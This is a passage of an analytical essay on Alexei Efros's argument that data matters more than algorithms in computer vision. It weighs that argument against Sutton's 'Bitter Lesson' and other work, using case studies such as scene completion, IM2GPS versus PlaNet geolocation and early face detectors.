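# Alexei Efros's argument that data, not algorithms, drives progress in computer vision and AI

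## What Efros claims, and how it differs from two similar claims

Alexei Efros is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on computer graphics and on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with interpreting images. He received the 2016 ACM Prize in Computing for his data-driven approach to both. For more than twenty years, he has argued that his field credits clever algorithms for advances that came mostly from larger or better datasets.

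In this argument, data means the examples a system learns from or searches, such as photographs, text, video or recordings of robots. The algorithm is the method engineers apply to those examples, including the model's design and training procedure. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run the system. Efros often contrasts two algorithms. Nearest-neighbour search answers a query by finding the stored examples most similar to it and copying or averaging the information attached to them. A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by running examples through the network and correcting its errors.

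Efros traces his conviction partly to his own eyesight. He has seen poorly since birth, but he told Quanta Magazine in *The Computing Pioneer Helping AI See* (2023) that his memory filled in so much of what he missed that most people never noticed his poor sight. He concluded that seeing may depend less on pixels than on memory. In lectures he shows Monet's painting of the Gare Saint-Lazare, in which people readily see a steam engine arriving where the canvas has little more than a splotch of paint. They fill in the engine from past experience, and the closest thing a machine has to past experience is a dataset.

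### Three claims under one slogan

Efros's best-known claim is that vision researchers have historically given data too little credit. In his September 2024 lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Are We (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit?*, he described how they used to divide their time. They spent a year on the algorithm, a couple of weeks on the features (the measurements that the algorithm takes from each image), and the night before the deadline finding some data. He calls this attitude "scientific narcissism", meaning that, other things being equal, researchers prefer to credit their own cleverness, which goes into the algorithm while the data is "just sitting there". His standard example is face detection around 2000, where, by his account, only one of three methods that performed about equally well made it into the textbooks. He thought the habit persisted in 2024, and as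 evidence he showed a word cloud of a long document on the future of AI then circulating in Silicon Valley, in which the word "data" was tiny. One document is weak evidence, but it illustrates the view he was arguing against.

He also argues that whenever a system improves, researchers should work out how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from the data. Someone who believes algorithms have produced most of the progress could fully accept this claim about method, since testing that belief also requires holding one factor fixed while changing the other.

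The third claim is that the amount of available data is the best predictor of an AI system's success. Efros said in Heidelberg that when people ask him whether a system will work, he looks at how much data is available.

These claims need different evidence. The historical one needs past cases in which somebody changed the data and kept the algorithm, or the reverse. The predictive one needs dated forecasts. The predictive claim is also in tension with the end of the Heidelberg lecture, where Efros said that large-scale data is clearly necessary but "not sufficient", and that there is plenty of room for algorithmic insight. If data is necessary but not sufficient, we can predict failure where it is missing, but we can't predict success just because it is plentiful. Calling the amount of data the best predictor of success is therefore a further, uncertain empirical claim.

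Efros made this qualification as early as 2011, in a set of lecture slides titled *The Promise and Peril of Big Data*. He wrote that large-scale data is "necessary, but certainly not sufficient, to solve recognition", which means naming the objects in pictures. He used a rough count to support the claim that it is necessary. Handwritten digits come in 10 kinds with perhaps 1,000 variations each, which makes 10,000 cases, and the standard digit dataset held 60,000 examples. The visual world has perhaps 100,000 kinds of object with 10,000 variations each, in features such as pose, scale and lighting. That makes a billion cases, yet researchers were training recognition systems on 15 examples per category. These figures are guesses, but there would still be a gap if they were off by a factor of a hundred.

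He gave two reasons for the second half. The first is bias. People upload holiday pictures and flattering views of landmarks, so the internet is not a random sample of what there is to see. He and Antonio Torralba had trained a classifier to identify which of twelve research datasets an image came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. The second reason is the long tail. A few kinds of object account for most of the data, and the rest are so rare that, as he put it, there will never be enough examples.

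His account of what is missing has changed since. His 2023 slides, *Engineering AI vs. Science AI*, list two ingredients for "true AI", a focus on data over algorithms and "emergent objectives". By emergent objectives he seems to mean goals that arise over a long existence in the world, as they did in evolution, instead of targets that a designer writes down. He wrote that data grounds a system in the world but alone is good only for "mimicry and pastiche". In 2011 he located the shortfall in the data itself, in 2023 he located it in the goals, and in 2024 he attributed the remaining part to algorithms. How to test "necessary but not sufficient" depends on which of these he means, and only the last is relevant to the historical claim.

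Efros's later statements put the emphasis back on data. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Maryland, *We Are (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit* (2025), he calls the role of data "singularly crucial" and suggests that the field may still underestimate it. He promised examples of very simple algorithms combined with "the right data", so his claim is about the kind of data as well as the quantity. In his slides for Berkeley's computer vision course in spring 2026, *Data, Data, Data… Watson, I need Data!*, he repeats the charge of scientific narcissism and attributes "(much of)" the magic to data.

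### Stone soup

In Heidelberg, Efros borrowed a parable from Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley. It adapts a folk tale in which hungry travellers tell villagers that they can make soup from stones. The travellers put stones in a pot of water and say that an onion would improve the soup, then potatoes, then a chicken, until the villagers have supplied the ingredients for a real soup and marvel that it came from stones. In the AI version, technology executives promise intelligence from a few algorithms: gradient descent (adjusting weights step by step to reduce error), transformers (the network design behind current language models) and next-token prediction (training a model to guess the next piece of a text). They then say that the result would be better with more data, and better still if people rated the answers and users learned to phrase their questions well, and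 at the end everyone admires the algorithms.

Gopnik's emphasis is a little different. The Templeton Foundation reported that she offered the stone soup tale as a replacement for the story of the golem, the clay figure that comes to life, and stressed that the villagers make something richer by pooling what they have than any of them could make alone. Efros uses the tale to divide credit between data and algorithms, but it overstates his view, because the stones add nothing to the soup and he says that algorithms matter.

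The parable also counts human ratings, and even users' skill, as "data". This broader definition makes the thesis easier to defend but harder to test. Training on human ratings requires both the ratings and a procedure for using them to change the model's weights. Crediting the whole improvement to data skips the measurement Efros asks others to make.

### "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

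Efros takes his favourite phrase from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. They began with the physicist Eugene Wigner's essay on why formulas as short as f = ma explain so much of physics. Sciences that involve people, they wrote, have not found such simple formulas. Economists cannot model behaviour neatly, and an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages. They advised researchers to stop acting as if the goal were an elegant theory and to use very large amounts of data.

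Most of the evidence Halevy and his co-authors gave concerned language. The Brown Corpus, a collection of English text that one of them had used as a student, contained a million words. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, which was full of misspellings and broken sentences and lacked the Brown Corpus's hand-corrected grammatical labels. They judged that the millionfold increase in size outweighed these drawbacks. They also asked why speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded while tasks that looked easier, such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence, lagged behind. Their explanation was that people translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes, producing huge numbers of inputs paired with correct outputs, while hardly anyone labels parts of speech unless a researcher pays for it.

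The same approach can recover meanings that nobody wrote down. For example, a program can learn that "Company" and "Company Name" are the same kind of column heading by searching millions of web tables. It looks for pairs of headings that rarely appear in the same table but appear alongside the same other headings. Such pairs are probably synonyms.

Halevy and colleagues concluded from cases like these that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. This comparison changes both the model and the amount of data, so it cannot show which model would win on equal data. Their article also cites an experiment by Efros himself that changed only the amount of data. In *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (2007), James Hays and Efros filled holes in pictures with pieces of similar pictures. The same algorithm gave poor results with thousands of photographs and good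 results with millions. This shows that more data can make a simple method work, but not what a better method could have done with the small collection. The two sources are also not independent, because Efros cites the 2009 article in support of his thesis and the article relies in part on his experiment.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also treats the algorithm as important. It says the trillion-word corpus could serve as a complete model for certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the ..."

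The 2009 text names economics and language as subjects without elegant equations, and Efros's slides add psychology, genetics and AI. He argues that these subjects lack such equations because they are products of evolution, full of accidents that happened once and then stuck. He illustrates this with two problems from film graphics. An artist can simulate smoke convincingly by running the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. No comparable equation exists for redwood bark, because its pattern depends on the tree's genes, the place, the weather and perhaps the squirrels. A formula would need tens of thousands of parameters, so it is easier to photograph many trees.

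Computer vision includes both kinds of problem. In 2011 Efros distinguished between vision as measurement, such as working out depth in metres from two views, and vision as understanding, whose output is a human concept such as "chair". Geometry provides much exact theory for measurement, so his thesis is strongest for understanding.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Ten years after the Google article, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from rewards by trial and error), published a short essay that became far better known. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing compute do far better than methods built on human knowledge. He reasoned that the price of computation falls exponentially but looks constant over a single research project, so a researcher who wants a result soon builds in knowledge of the subject.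 In his account, this always helps at first, but the benefit later levels off, and the added knowledge can even obstruct progress because it complicates the method and makes it less suited to using more computation.

He gave four cases. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search through possible moves beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, a program succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and neural networks later continued this shift away from built-in knowledge. In vision, researchers replaced searching for edges and hand-designed features with neural networks that assume very little about images.

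Sutton and Efros agree about hand-built knowledge, and for much the same reasons. Sutton says that building in knowledge personally satisfies the researcher, which is close to what Efros calls scientific narcissism. He also describes the contents of minds as irredeemably complex, much as Efros describes bark. One of Efros's 2026 slides notes that the Google article came a "Decade before" *The Bitter Lesson*. That claim to priority is fair for the case against elegant rules, but the thesis about compute is Sutton's own. Halevy and his co-authors mention computing time only to say that their methods need an amount proportional to the data and are often easy to spread over many machines.

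Sutton and Efros differ on what replaces hand-built knowledge. Sutton credits compute, applied through search and learning, and in his four cases he mentions large training sets only once, under speech. Efros credits data. Chess shows the difference best, since by Sutton's account learning played no big role in the 1997 program. It won by calculation, using the rules of the game to work out the consequences of each move. Chess, like smoke, has short, exact laws, and Efros's argument was never about such domains. Nobody can write down such laws for recognising chairs, so compute is no use there without examples.

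### The dispute over human data

Language models, which learn mainly by predicting human-written text, use enormous amounts of both compute and data, so both camps could cite them as support. Sutton does not. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the losing approach in the bitter lesson.

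Patel objected that models could start from human text and then learn from experience, and that models built this way had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that researchers could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that doing so had always turned out badly. He speculated that this was because people get locked into their approach. He treated mathematics as a separate case, closer to computation, whereas a system has to learn about the empirical world from the consequences of its actions. The reply defends his position but also narrows it. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

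Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing at the IT University of Copenhagen, responded to Sutton's 2019 essay in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026; LLMs are large language models). She points out that the essay concerns the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and doesn't address the knowledge of the millions of people who wrote the training text. She argues that scaling has made the field more dependent on those people's knowledge. In her view, the comparison with games misled readers. A game program can generate as many positions as it needs, select which ones to train on, and get information of uniform quality, whereas people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. In her slides for the piece, she allows that synthetic data (training examples from a model or simulator) can teach a model the form of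 a summary, but not the facts that go into it.

She concludes that a system unavoidably depends on people when human knowledge is a large part of what it models, and she explicitly excludes physics and abstract logic. With that exception, her view and Sutton's are less opposed than they look. His best cases are games with exact rules, such as chess, where a program can find out by itself whether a move wins. Hers are facts, customs and usages that keep changing and that only people can report, such as the meaning of a new slang word.

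Efros's view falls between those of Rogers and Sutton. Mihai reported in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* that Efros was asked about novelty in art at a Heidelberg press conference. He said that programs had found original moves in chess because a game is a closed system with simple rules, and he did not expect the same of literature or music. Rogers makes the same distinction. But Efros also shares much of Sutton's distaste for imitation. In his late 2021 essay *Learning from the ground up*, he compared AI that learns from human labels and texts to a student who skips the lectures and crams for the exam. He preferred self-supervised learning on raw sensory data, in which a system trains on unlabelled material by predicting some parts of it from others.

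Sutton would call a stream of sensations and consequences "experience" and Efros would call it data, so that part of their disagreement is about terminology. They disagree in substance about whether compute can generate data. Sutton's Go example depends on a program that produced its own training games, using the rules of Go as a simulator. Efros told a questioner in Heidelberg that he does not believe in synthetic data, because new data has to add new information and a model's output mostly blends what the model already contains. He made an exception for a really good simulator of the visual world, which he thought nobody yet knew how to build, and added that he might be wrong.

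### Why the record rarely separates data from compute

Even where the two theses disagree, past successes seldom settle the matter, and a rule of thumb for training neural networks shows why:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of training examples it processes, which for a language model are counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how the weight should change takes about 4 more. The rule fits transformers trained on text. Many image networks apply the same weight at many places in a picture, so their constant is larger, but compute is still proportional to D.

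Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. Training the same model on ten times as much text takes ten times as many operations. If the result is better, Efros can credit the data and Sutton can credit the compute, and both describe the same event. In practice, developers usually enlarge the model too, so model size, data and compute all rise together from one generation to the next. In the same release, they often also change the training algorithm, which this calculation leaves out.

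Separating the factors requires an experiment. Because D counts every example processed, including repeats, ten passes over 2 billion tokens take as much compute as one pass over 20 billion. Training the same model both ways therefore holds compute fixed and shows how much fresh data improves the model. A related experiment keeps C fixed but increases N and reduces D, which tests whether a larger model that processes fewer examples performs better.

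Some periods in the field's history approximate the experiment. Gupta (2017), in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, credited the progress of computer vision since 2012 to deeper models, more computing power and large labelled datasets together. But he noted that the datasets had not kept pace, while leading networks had gone from 7 layers to 101. The year-to-year progress in that period is therefore hard to attribute to growing datasets, which is some evidence against the strong form of the historical claim.

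D also does not measure everything that matters about data. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a post from a vision laboratory at Brown University, compares image generators trained on billions of two-dimensional pictures with generators of three-dimensional shapes trained on fewer than a million objects. The shape generators seem to need far less data, though the post treats this as an observation that still has to be measured. If it holds up, a dataset's value depends on more than its size.

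Nearest-neighbour search removes one of the confounding factors because it has no weights to train, so the formula does not apply. It still needs compute for each query, and a plain search through two million photographs takes a hundred times as many comparisons as one through twenty thousand.

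## Filling holes and locating photographs by searching millions of images

Scene completion, a method for filling holes in photographs, was the first large nearest-neighbour system that Efros developed with his student James Hays. A typical hole is left by deleting a garbage truck from a picture of an Italian piazza. The best programs before 2007 filled such holes by extending textures and outlines from the rest of the picture. Hays and Efros thought one picture rarely holds enough material for this. If the hole covers the whole sky, there is no sky left to copy, and replacing a missing building with a copy of its neighbour leaves an obvious duplicate. They therefore took the missing piece from other people's photographs.

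### How scene completion works

Hays and Efros downloaded about 2.3 million unlabelled photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They took everything in 30 groups devoted to landscapes, travel and cities, with names like "lonely planet" and "rural decay", and added the results of keyword searches.

To fill a hole in a picture, the program first looks for photographs of similar scenes. It describes every photograph with gist, a set of measurements of how strongly edges run in six directions, at five levels of detail, in each cell of a 4×4 grid. That makes 480 numbers, and the colour of each cell adds 48 more. These numbers capture the rough layout of a scene but not which objects are in it. The program compares the damaged picture with every photograph in the collection by adding up the differences between their numbers. It discounts grid cells that the hole covers and counts edges about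 twice as heavily as colour. It keeps the 200 closest scenes.

Next, it lines up each of these scenes with the hole. It takes an 80-pixel-wide band around the hole, slides it across the matching photograph at three sizes, and looks for the position where the colours differ least. It penalises large shifts, because two scenes that really match should already be roughly aligned.

The program then has to join the two pictures without a visible edge. It chooses which pixels come from which picture using a graph cut, an algorithm that finds the boundary between two regions with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is low where both pictures change in the same way from one pixel to the next, even if one is brighter overall, because people hardly notice smooth shifts in brightness. The boundary may also cut into the undamaged part of the original, for a small added penalty. Poisson blending then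 recalculates the colours so that overall brightness and tint match across the seam while fine detail survives. The program scores every composite and shows the user the best 20.

In his Heidelberg lecture, *Are We (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit?*, Efros said that the program found the most similar photograph and filled the hole "with a little bit of computer graphics". The published method is more elaborate. It uses a scene descriptor that other researchers had designed, a seam rule that Hays and Efros devised, and a score that combines four measures. Filling one hole took about five minutes on 15 processors, or well over an hour on one. The user then picks the best of 20 results, which improves the outcome. The method is simple mainly in that it has no trained model and no information about what a building or a road is.

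### Ten thousand photographs against a million

The improvement from ten thousand photographs to a million, the result that matters most for Efros's argument, takes up only two sentences of the article. Hays and Efros explained that gist is so crude that two pictures reliably show the same kind of scene only when their gist numbers are very close, and a larger collection is more likely to contain such a close match. They called the results with ten thousand photographs "very discouraging" and the improvement with a million a "qualitative leap", but these were impressions, and they did not publish a measured comparison of the two sizes.

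They tested how convincing the finished pictures were by asking twenty people to each judge whether 51 pictures were real or manipulated. A third were untouched photographs, a third came from scene completion, and a third came from an earlier method by Criminisi and colleagues that copies material from within the picture. With unlimited time, participants judged 37% of the scene completions real, compared with 10% for the earlier method. They accepted only 87% of the real photographs, so they were looking hard for signs of tampering. After ten seconds, they had marked 34% of the scene completions as fake, compared with 69% of the earlier method's pictures and 3% of the real photographs.

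This shows that scene completion worked better than its rival, but not why. The two methods differ in algorithm as well as data, and no participant saw results from a version that used ten thousand photographs.

Some of the program's results had visible seams in the texture, and others contained half an object because it could not tell where objects end. Unusual scenes had no good match in the collection. The older method did better on evenly textured backgrounds, because the area around the hole usually contains exactly the right texture and another photograph is unlikely to. For those pictures, the rest of the picture was more useful data than 2.3 million photographs of other places. Hays and Efros suggested combining the two approaches.

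### Why more photographs bring closer matches

A calculation that does not come from Hays and Efros illustrates why size could matter so much. Imagine N photographs spread evenly through a space with d dimensions, where each dimension is one independent way in which scenes can vary. Each photograph then has 1/N of the volume to itself. A cube of that volume has sides of length N^(−1/d), so the distance from a new picture to its nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion:

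typical distance ∝ N^(−1/d)

With 10⁶ photographs instead of 10⁴, the distance to the nearest match in d dimensions is 0.32 times as large if d = 4, 0.63 times if d = 10, and still 0.95 times if d = 100. Halving the distance takes 2^d times as many photographs, which is 16 times as many for d = 4 and about 10³⁰ times for d = 100.

Scene completion describes each photograph with 528 numbers. If photographs varied independently in all of them, a collection a hundred times larger would have shortened the distances to the closest matches by less than 1%, and nobody would have noticed a large improvement. Scenes must therefore vary in far fewer ways than the 528 numbers allow. This is plausible because the sky is usually above the ground and tourists stand in the same spots. In one test, the program replaced the scaffolding on a cathedral with part of another photograph of the same cathedral.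 Real photographs also cluster around popular subjects, so a larger collection helps much more with a famous square than with an unusual scene.

Hays and Efros reached the same conclusion without the formula, arguing that the number of possible images is effectively infinite but the number of meaningfully different scenes may not be astronomically large. Hays limited the claim to whole scenes. In his doctoral thesis, *Large Scale Scene Matching for Graphics and Vision* (2009), he wrote that brute-force matching "will not solve all of computer vision" and that a photograph of several people in motion is "one in the lifetime of the universe".

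Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman independently found a similar effect using pictures shrunk to 32×32 pixels. According to Efros's 2026 slides, they entered 75,000 nouns into search engines and spent a year downloading 80 million images. They could then colour a black-and-white photograph by averaging the colours of its nearest neighbours. A picture of that size is made up of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ different pictures are possible. Eighty million would be far too small a sample if real scenes were spread evenly among them. In his 2017 slides, *How to stop worrying and learn to love Nearest Neighbors*, Efros concluded more generally that with enough data most things are "close-by", even for "dumb distance metrics".

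The collection was so large that nobody checked it. In 2020 Torralba, Fergus and Freeman withdrew it after other researchers found racist and sexist slurs among its labels. The pictures were too numerous and too small to clean up by hand.

Efros also asks whether people could store enough images for human vision to plausibly work by lookup. He cites an experiment in which 14 people viewed 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then picked which of two pictures they had seen. They were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, and 87% of the time when it showed the same object in a different state, such as open instead of closed. But in an unpublished follow-up, people could not recognise meaningless textures with the same basic statistics as real scenes. People evidently remember pictures by what they mean, so raw storage is not the whole explanation.

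### Guessing where a photograph comes from

In 2008 Hays and Efros applied their search to a recognition problem with IM2GPS, which estimates where on Earth someone took a photograph. It searches 6 million Flickr photographs tagged with GPS coordinates, and the locations of the closest matches act as votes on a world map. It can also use these matches to estimate anything recorded on a map, such as population density or land cover.

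Hays and Efros reported geolocation results up to 30 times better than chance. Chance is a weak baseline because photographers are not spread evenly over the globe. *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era* (Vo, Jacobs and Hays, 2017) used a stricter baseline, always guessing London, the region with the most photographs, and found it much better than a random guess.

Google researchers Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) returned to the problem with a neural network called PlaNet. They divided the Earth into 26,263 cells, with small cells where people take many photographs and large ones elsewhere. They then trained the network on 91 million photographs to estimate the probability that a picture came from each cell. PlaNet clearly outperformed IM2GPS, but it used about 14 times as much data.

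Efros says he reviewed the Google paper and asked for a comparison with the amount of data held constant. By his account in the Heidelberg lecture, the authors supplied one, and their network did "no better than simple nearest neighbor" and in some regimes slightly worse. The Google paper came eight years after IM2GPS, although Efros said 15 years and Mihai's write-up of the lecture dates the paper to 2008.

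Efros is the only source for his part in the review, but the published record is consistent with his account. In the February 2016 preprint, Weyand and colleagues say only that the extra data gave PlaNet an advantage. In the conference version, published later that year, they added a PlaNet trained on 6.2 million photographs, so readers can check the result without relying on Efros's memory.

Vo and his co-authors, who included Hays, used the same 237 test photographs, so their results and PlaNet's can be compared in one table. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each system placed within a given distance of the right location.

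| System | Photographs | Street (1 km) | City (25 km) | Region (200 km) | Country (750 km) | Continent (2,500 km) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IM2GPS, 2008 version | 6 million | – | 12.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 | 47.0 |
| IM2GPS, later version | 6 million | 2.5 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
| PlaNet | 0.9 million | 0.4 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 21.6 | 43.5 |
| PlaNet | 6.2 million | 6.3 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 45.6 | 65.8 |
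| PlaNet | 91 million | 8.4 | 24.5 | 37.6 | 53.6 | 71.3 |
| Vo and colleagues, network alone | 6 million | 6.8 | 21.9 | 34.6 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
| Vo and colleagues, single nearest neighbour | 6 million | 12.7 | 33.3 | 40.9 | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| Vo and colleagues, 100 nearest neighbours | 6 million | 12.2 | 33.3 | 44.3 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| Vo and colleagues, 100 nearest neighbours | 28 million | 14.4 | 33.3 | 47.7 | 61.6 | 73.4 |

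When each used about 6 million photographs, PlaNet did slightly worse than the later IM2GPS at the city and region scales and better at the other three. In a test of 237 photographs, IM2GPS correctly placed about nine more than PlaNet at city scale and five more at region scale, while PlaNet correctly placed about 24 more at country scale and 33 more at continent scale. Efros was right that the network did worse in some cases, but calling it "no better" overall understates its results.

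The later IM2GPS also went beyond simple nearest-neighbour search. It finds similar photographs, groups them by location, trains a new classifier for each group and chooses the group whose classifier gives the query the highest score. Hays reported in his thesis that better features and this kind of training at query time doubled the accuracy of his baseline, so algorithmic changes were already making a large difference within the nearest-neighbour project. The plain 2008 version, which is closest to what Efros calls "brain dead lookup", was less accurate than the version of PlaNet trained on an equal amount of data at every scale for which there is a figure.

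The comparison also put PlaNet at a disadvantage, because its photographs came from random websites, while the IM2GPS photographs and the test photographs all came from Flickr. Vo and colleagues removed that difference by training a network on the IM2GPS collection. It tied with the later IM2GPS at city scale and beat it at every other scale. But they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, so their network had learned from more data in total.

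PlaNet's own results are better evidence for Efros. When trained on 0.9 million photographs, the network did worse than the 2008 version of IM2GPS, an older method that used more data. Increasing the training set to 6.2 million photographs raised PlaNet's accuracy at city scale from 3.8% to 18.1%. A further increase of almost fifteenfold added only 6.4 percentage points.

Efros also said that the network was in effect acting as a fast nearest-neighbour machine. Weyand and colleagues tested something close to this by running a nearest-neighbour search over PlaNet's own 6.2 million photographs, using features from another network they had trained on landmarks. The search did better at street scale, 9.3% to 6.3%, partly because it could return exact coordinates while PlaNet could only predict a cell. When they restricted the search to the same cells, the two did equally well at street and city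 scale, but PlaNet did better at region scale, 30.0% to 23.6%. Efros's description therefore fits the recognition of particular places better than that of general landscapes, where the network seems to have learned something that a nearest-neighbour search does not capture. The network also takes up only 377 megabytes, whereas the IM2GPS features for 6.2 million photographs would need 577 gigabytes.

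### What better features added

Vo and his co-authors came closest to separating the effect of the search from that of the image descriptions. They trained a network to assign photographs to regions of the Earth, then used 512 numbers from inside it, rather than its predictions, to describe each picture. They searched the original IM2GPS collection with these learned features. The single nearest neighbour gave the right city 33.3% of the time and the right country 53.2% of the time, up from 12.0% and 23.0% with the hand-designed features of 2008. This simple search matched or beat the full PlaNet at nearly every scale with about a fifteenth of the photographs.

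The result partly supports Efros, because nearest-neighbour search was an excellent method. Vo and colleagues argued that the visual world is too complex for a network of that time to memorise, while a search only has to store it. But the same 6 million photographs had been available in 2008. The way of describing them had changed since then, and this made more difference at city scale than giving PlaNet fifteen times as much data.

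Efros could reply that learned features also come from data, and the evidence partly supports this. On a separate test of 3,000 photographs, features from a network trained only on ImageNet, with no training on locations, put 17.0% in the right city, compared with 18.9% for features trained on the geotagged collection. Much of the value evidently came from labelled pictures that IM2GPS did not have. But turning those pictures into a useful description also required a suitable training method. The experiment shows that the representation matters a great deal, but not how much of the credit belongs to ImageNet and how much to the network.

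Expanding the search from 6 million to 28 million photographs left accuracy at city scale unchanged and raised it by only about 4 points at country scale. The 22 million new photographs alone did no better than the original 6 million. Vo and his co-authors attributed this to the test photographs coming from the same source as the original collection. Those 6 million photographs made up less than a quarter of the combined collection but supplied 53% of the closest matches.

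Later work also cut the amount of data needed. Muller Budack (2018) reported that a network that took account of scene type beat earlier systems, even though it did no image search and was trained on far fewer images than PlaNet. However, Haas (2024) observed in *PIGEON* that even the most capable models had depended heavily on a good match between training and test photographs, and did poorly on more varied collections, where most of the locations were new to them.

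## Does the algorithm matter when the data is the same?

When Efros reviewed the PlaNet paper, he asked for the comparison his argument depends on, which is two algorithms trained on the same amount of data. A full test also needs the reverse, one algorithm with two amounts of data. If S(A, D) is the score of algorithm A with data D, then

effect of the algorithm = S(A₂, D) − S(A₁, D)

effect of the data = S(A, D₂) − S(A, D₁)

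These effects may not add up to the total improvement. If the better algorithm also gains more from extra data, part of the improvement appears only when both change, and there is no principled way to credit that part to either the algorithm or the data.

### Three face detectors

Efros's standard example is face detection around 2000, which is a looser comparison because the groups trained on different pictures. His 2026 course slides still list the three detectors: a neural network from 1998, a naive Bayes classifier by Schneiderman and Kanade from 1999 (which combines evidence from many measurements as if they were independent), and a "boosted cascade" from 2001. In *Are We (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit?* he said that the algorithm "did not matter here at all". He says the detectors worked because these papers were the first to train on pictures without faces as well as pictures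 with them.

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) compares its cascade with published results for the other two detectors on 130 pictures containing 507 faces. A detector finds more faces if its users accept more false alarms, so the table gives the percentage of faces found at several false-alarm counts.

| Detector | 10 false alarms | 31 | 65 | 95 | 167 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
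| Neural network | 83.2 | 86.0 | – | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| Naive Bayes | – | – | 94.4 | – | – |
| Boosted cascade | 76.1 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Three cascades voting | 81.1 | 89.7 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

Efros is roughly right about accuracy, and Viola and Jones claimed only to match the best earlier results. The differences are not trivial, though. The single cascade missed fewer faces than the neural network at 95 false alarms (36 versus about 55) but more at 10 false alarms (121 versus about 85).

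His history is less accurate. In *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (1994), Sung and Poggio had already trained a detector on 47,316 examples, of which only 4,150 were faces. In *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (1998), Rowley, Baluja and Kanade say they adapted their way of collecting non-faces from that work. They began with 1,000 random images as non-faces, trained the network, and ran it on pictures of scenery. Every "face" it found there was a mistake, so they added up to 250 of them to the training set and trained again. By repeating this, they chose about 8,000 non-faces from the 146 million windows in 120 pictures.

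Pictures of scenery were easy to get, but choosing which windows to learn from was hard. Rowley and colleagues chose them with a procedure that used the detector's own errors. Efros counts the non-faces as data, but the method of finding them is an algorithm, so this case doesn't separate data from algorithms as neatly as he suggests.

Measuring how much the non-faces mattered would require training one of these detectors without them. The closest evidence in these papers is a remark by Viola and Jones about a detector by Fleuret and Geman that learned from faces alone. Its published example pictures each had between 2 and 10 false alarms, which seemed worse than earlier systems, but it had no scores on the standard test, so this is weak evidence in Efros's favour.

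Sung and Poggio came closer to a fixed-data test by varying parts of their own system. The system measured how far each window was from six typical face patterns and six typical non-face patterns, and a small neural network used those distances to decide whether the window contained a face. Changing the network's size and connections made little difference, but the choice of patterns and the way of measuring distance were both critical. Some algorithmic choices therefore mattered a great deal, even in the project that introduced the non-faces.

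The cascade's main advantage was speed, which the accuracy table doesn't show. It ran about 15 times as fast as the neural network and about 600 times as fast as the naive Bayes detector, and could process 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary desktop computer. Viola and Jones first computed a table in which each entry is the sum of the pixels above and to the left, so four look-ups give the total brightness of any rectangle. A training method called boosting then selected useful comparisons between neighbouring rectangles, giving extra weight in each round to the examples that earlier rounds got wrong. They arranged these comparisons in 38 stages, and a window had to pass every stage to count as a face. The first stage used only two comparisons and discarded about half of the non-faces. On average, the detector computed 8 of its 6,060 comparisons per window.

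They also tested the staged design separately. A single classifier using 200 comparisons was about as accurate as a cascade of ten stages using 20 each, but the cascade was almost ten times as fast. Its speed also let training use more data. A single large classifier could practically be trained on perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 non-faces, whereas training the last stages of a cascade could involve searching hundreds of millions for the few it still mistook for faces. Textbook writers therefore had a good reason to prefer this paper, even if scientific narcissism also played a part.

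### One prompt, three image generators

In the Heidelberg lecture, Efros made a similar comparison with modern image generators. He gave the prompt "squirrel reaching for a nut" to three systems. OpenAI's DALL-E uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Google's Parti generates a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. The third was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. All three produced a reasonable squirrel, which Efros attributed to their training on "more or less the same" very large amount of data.

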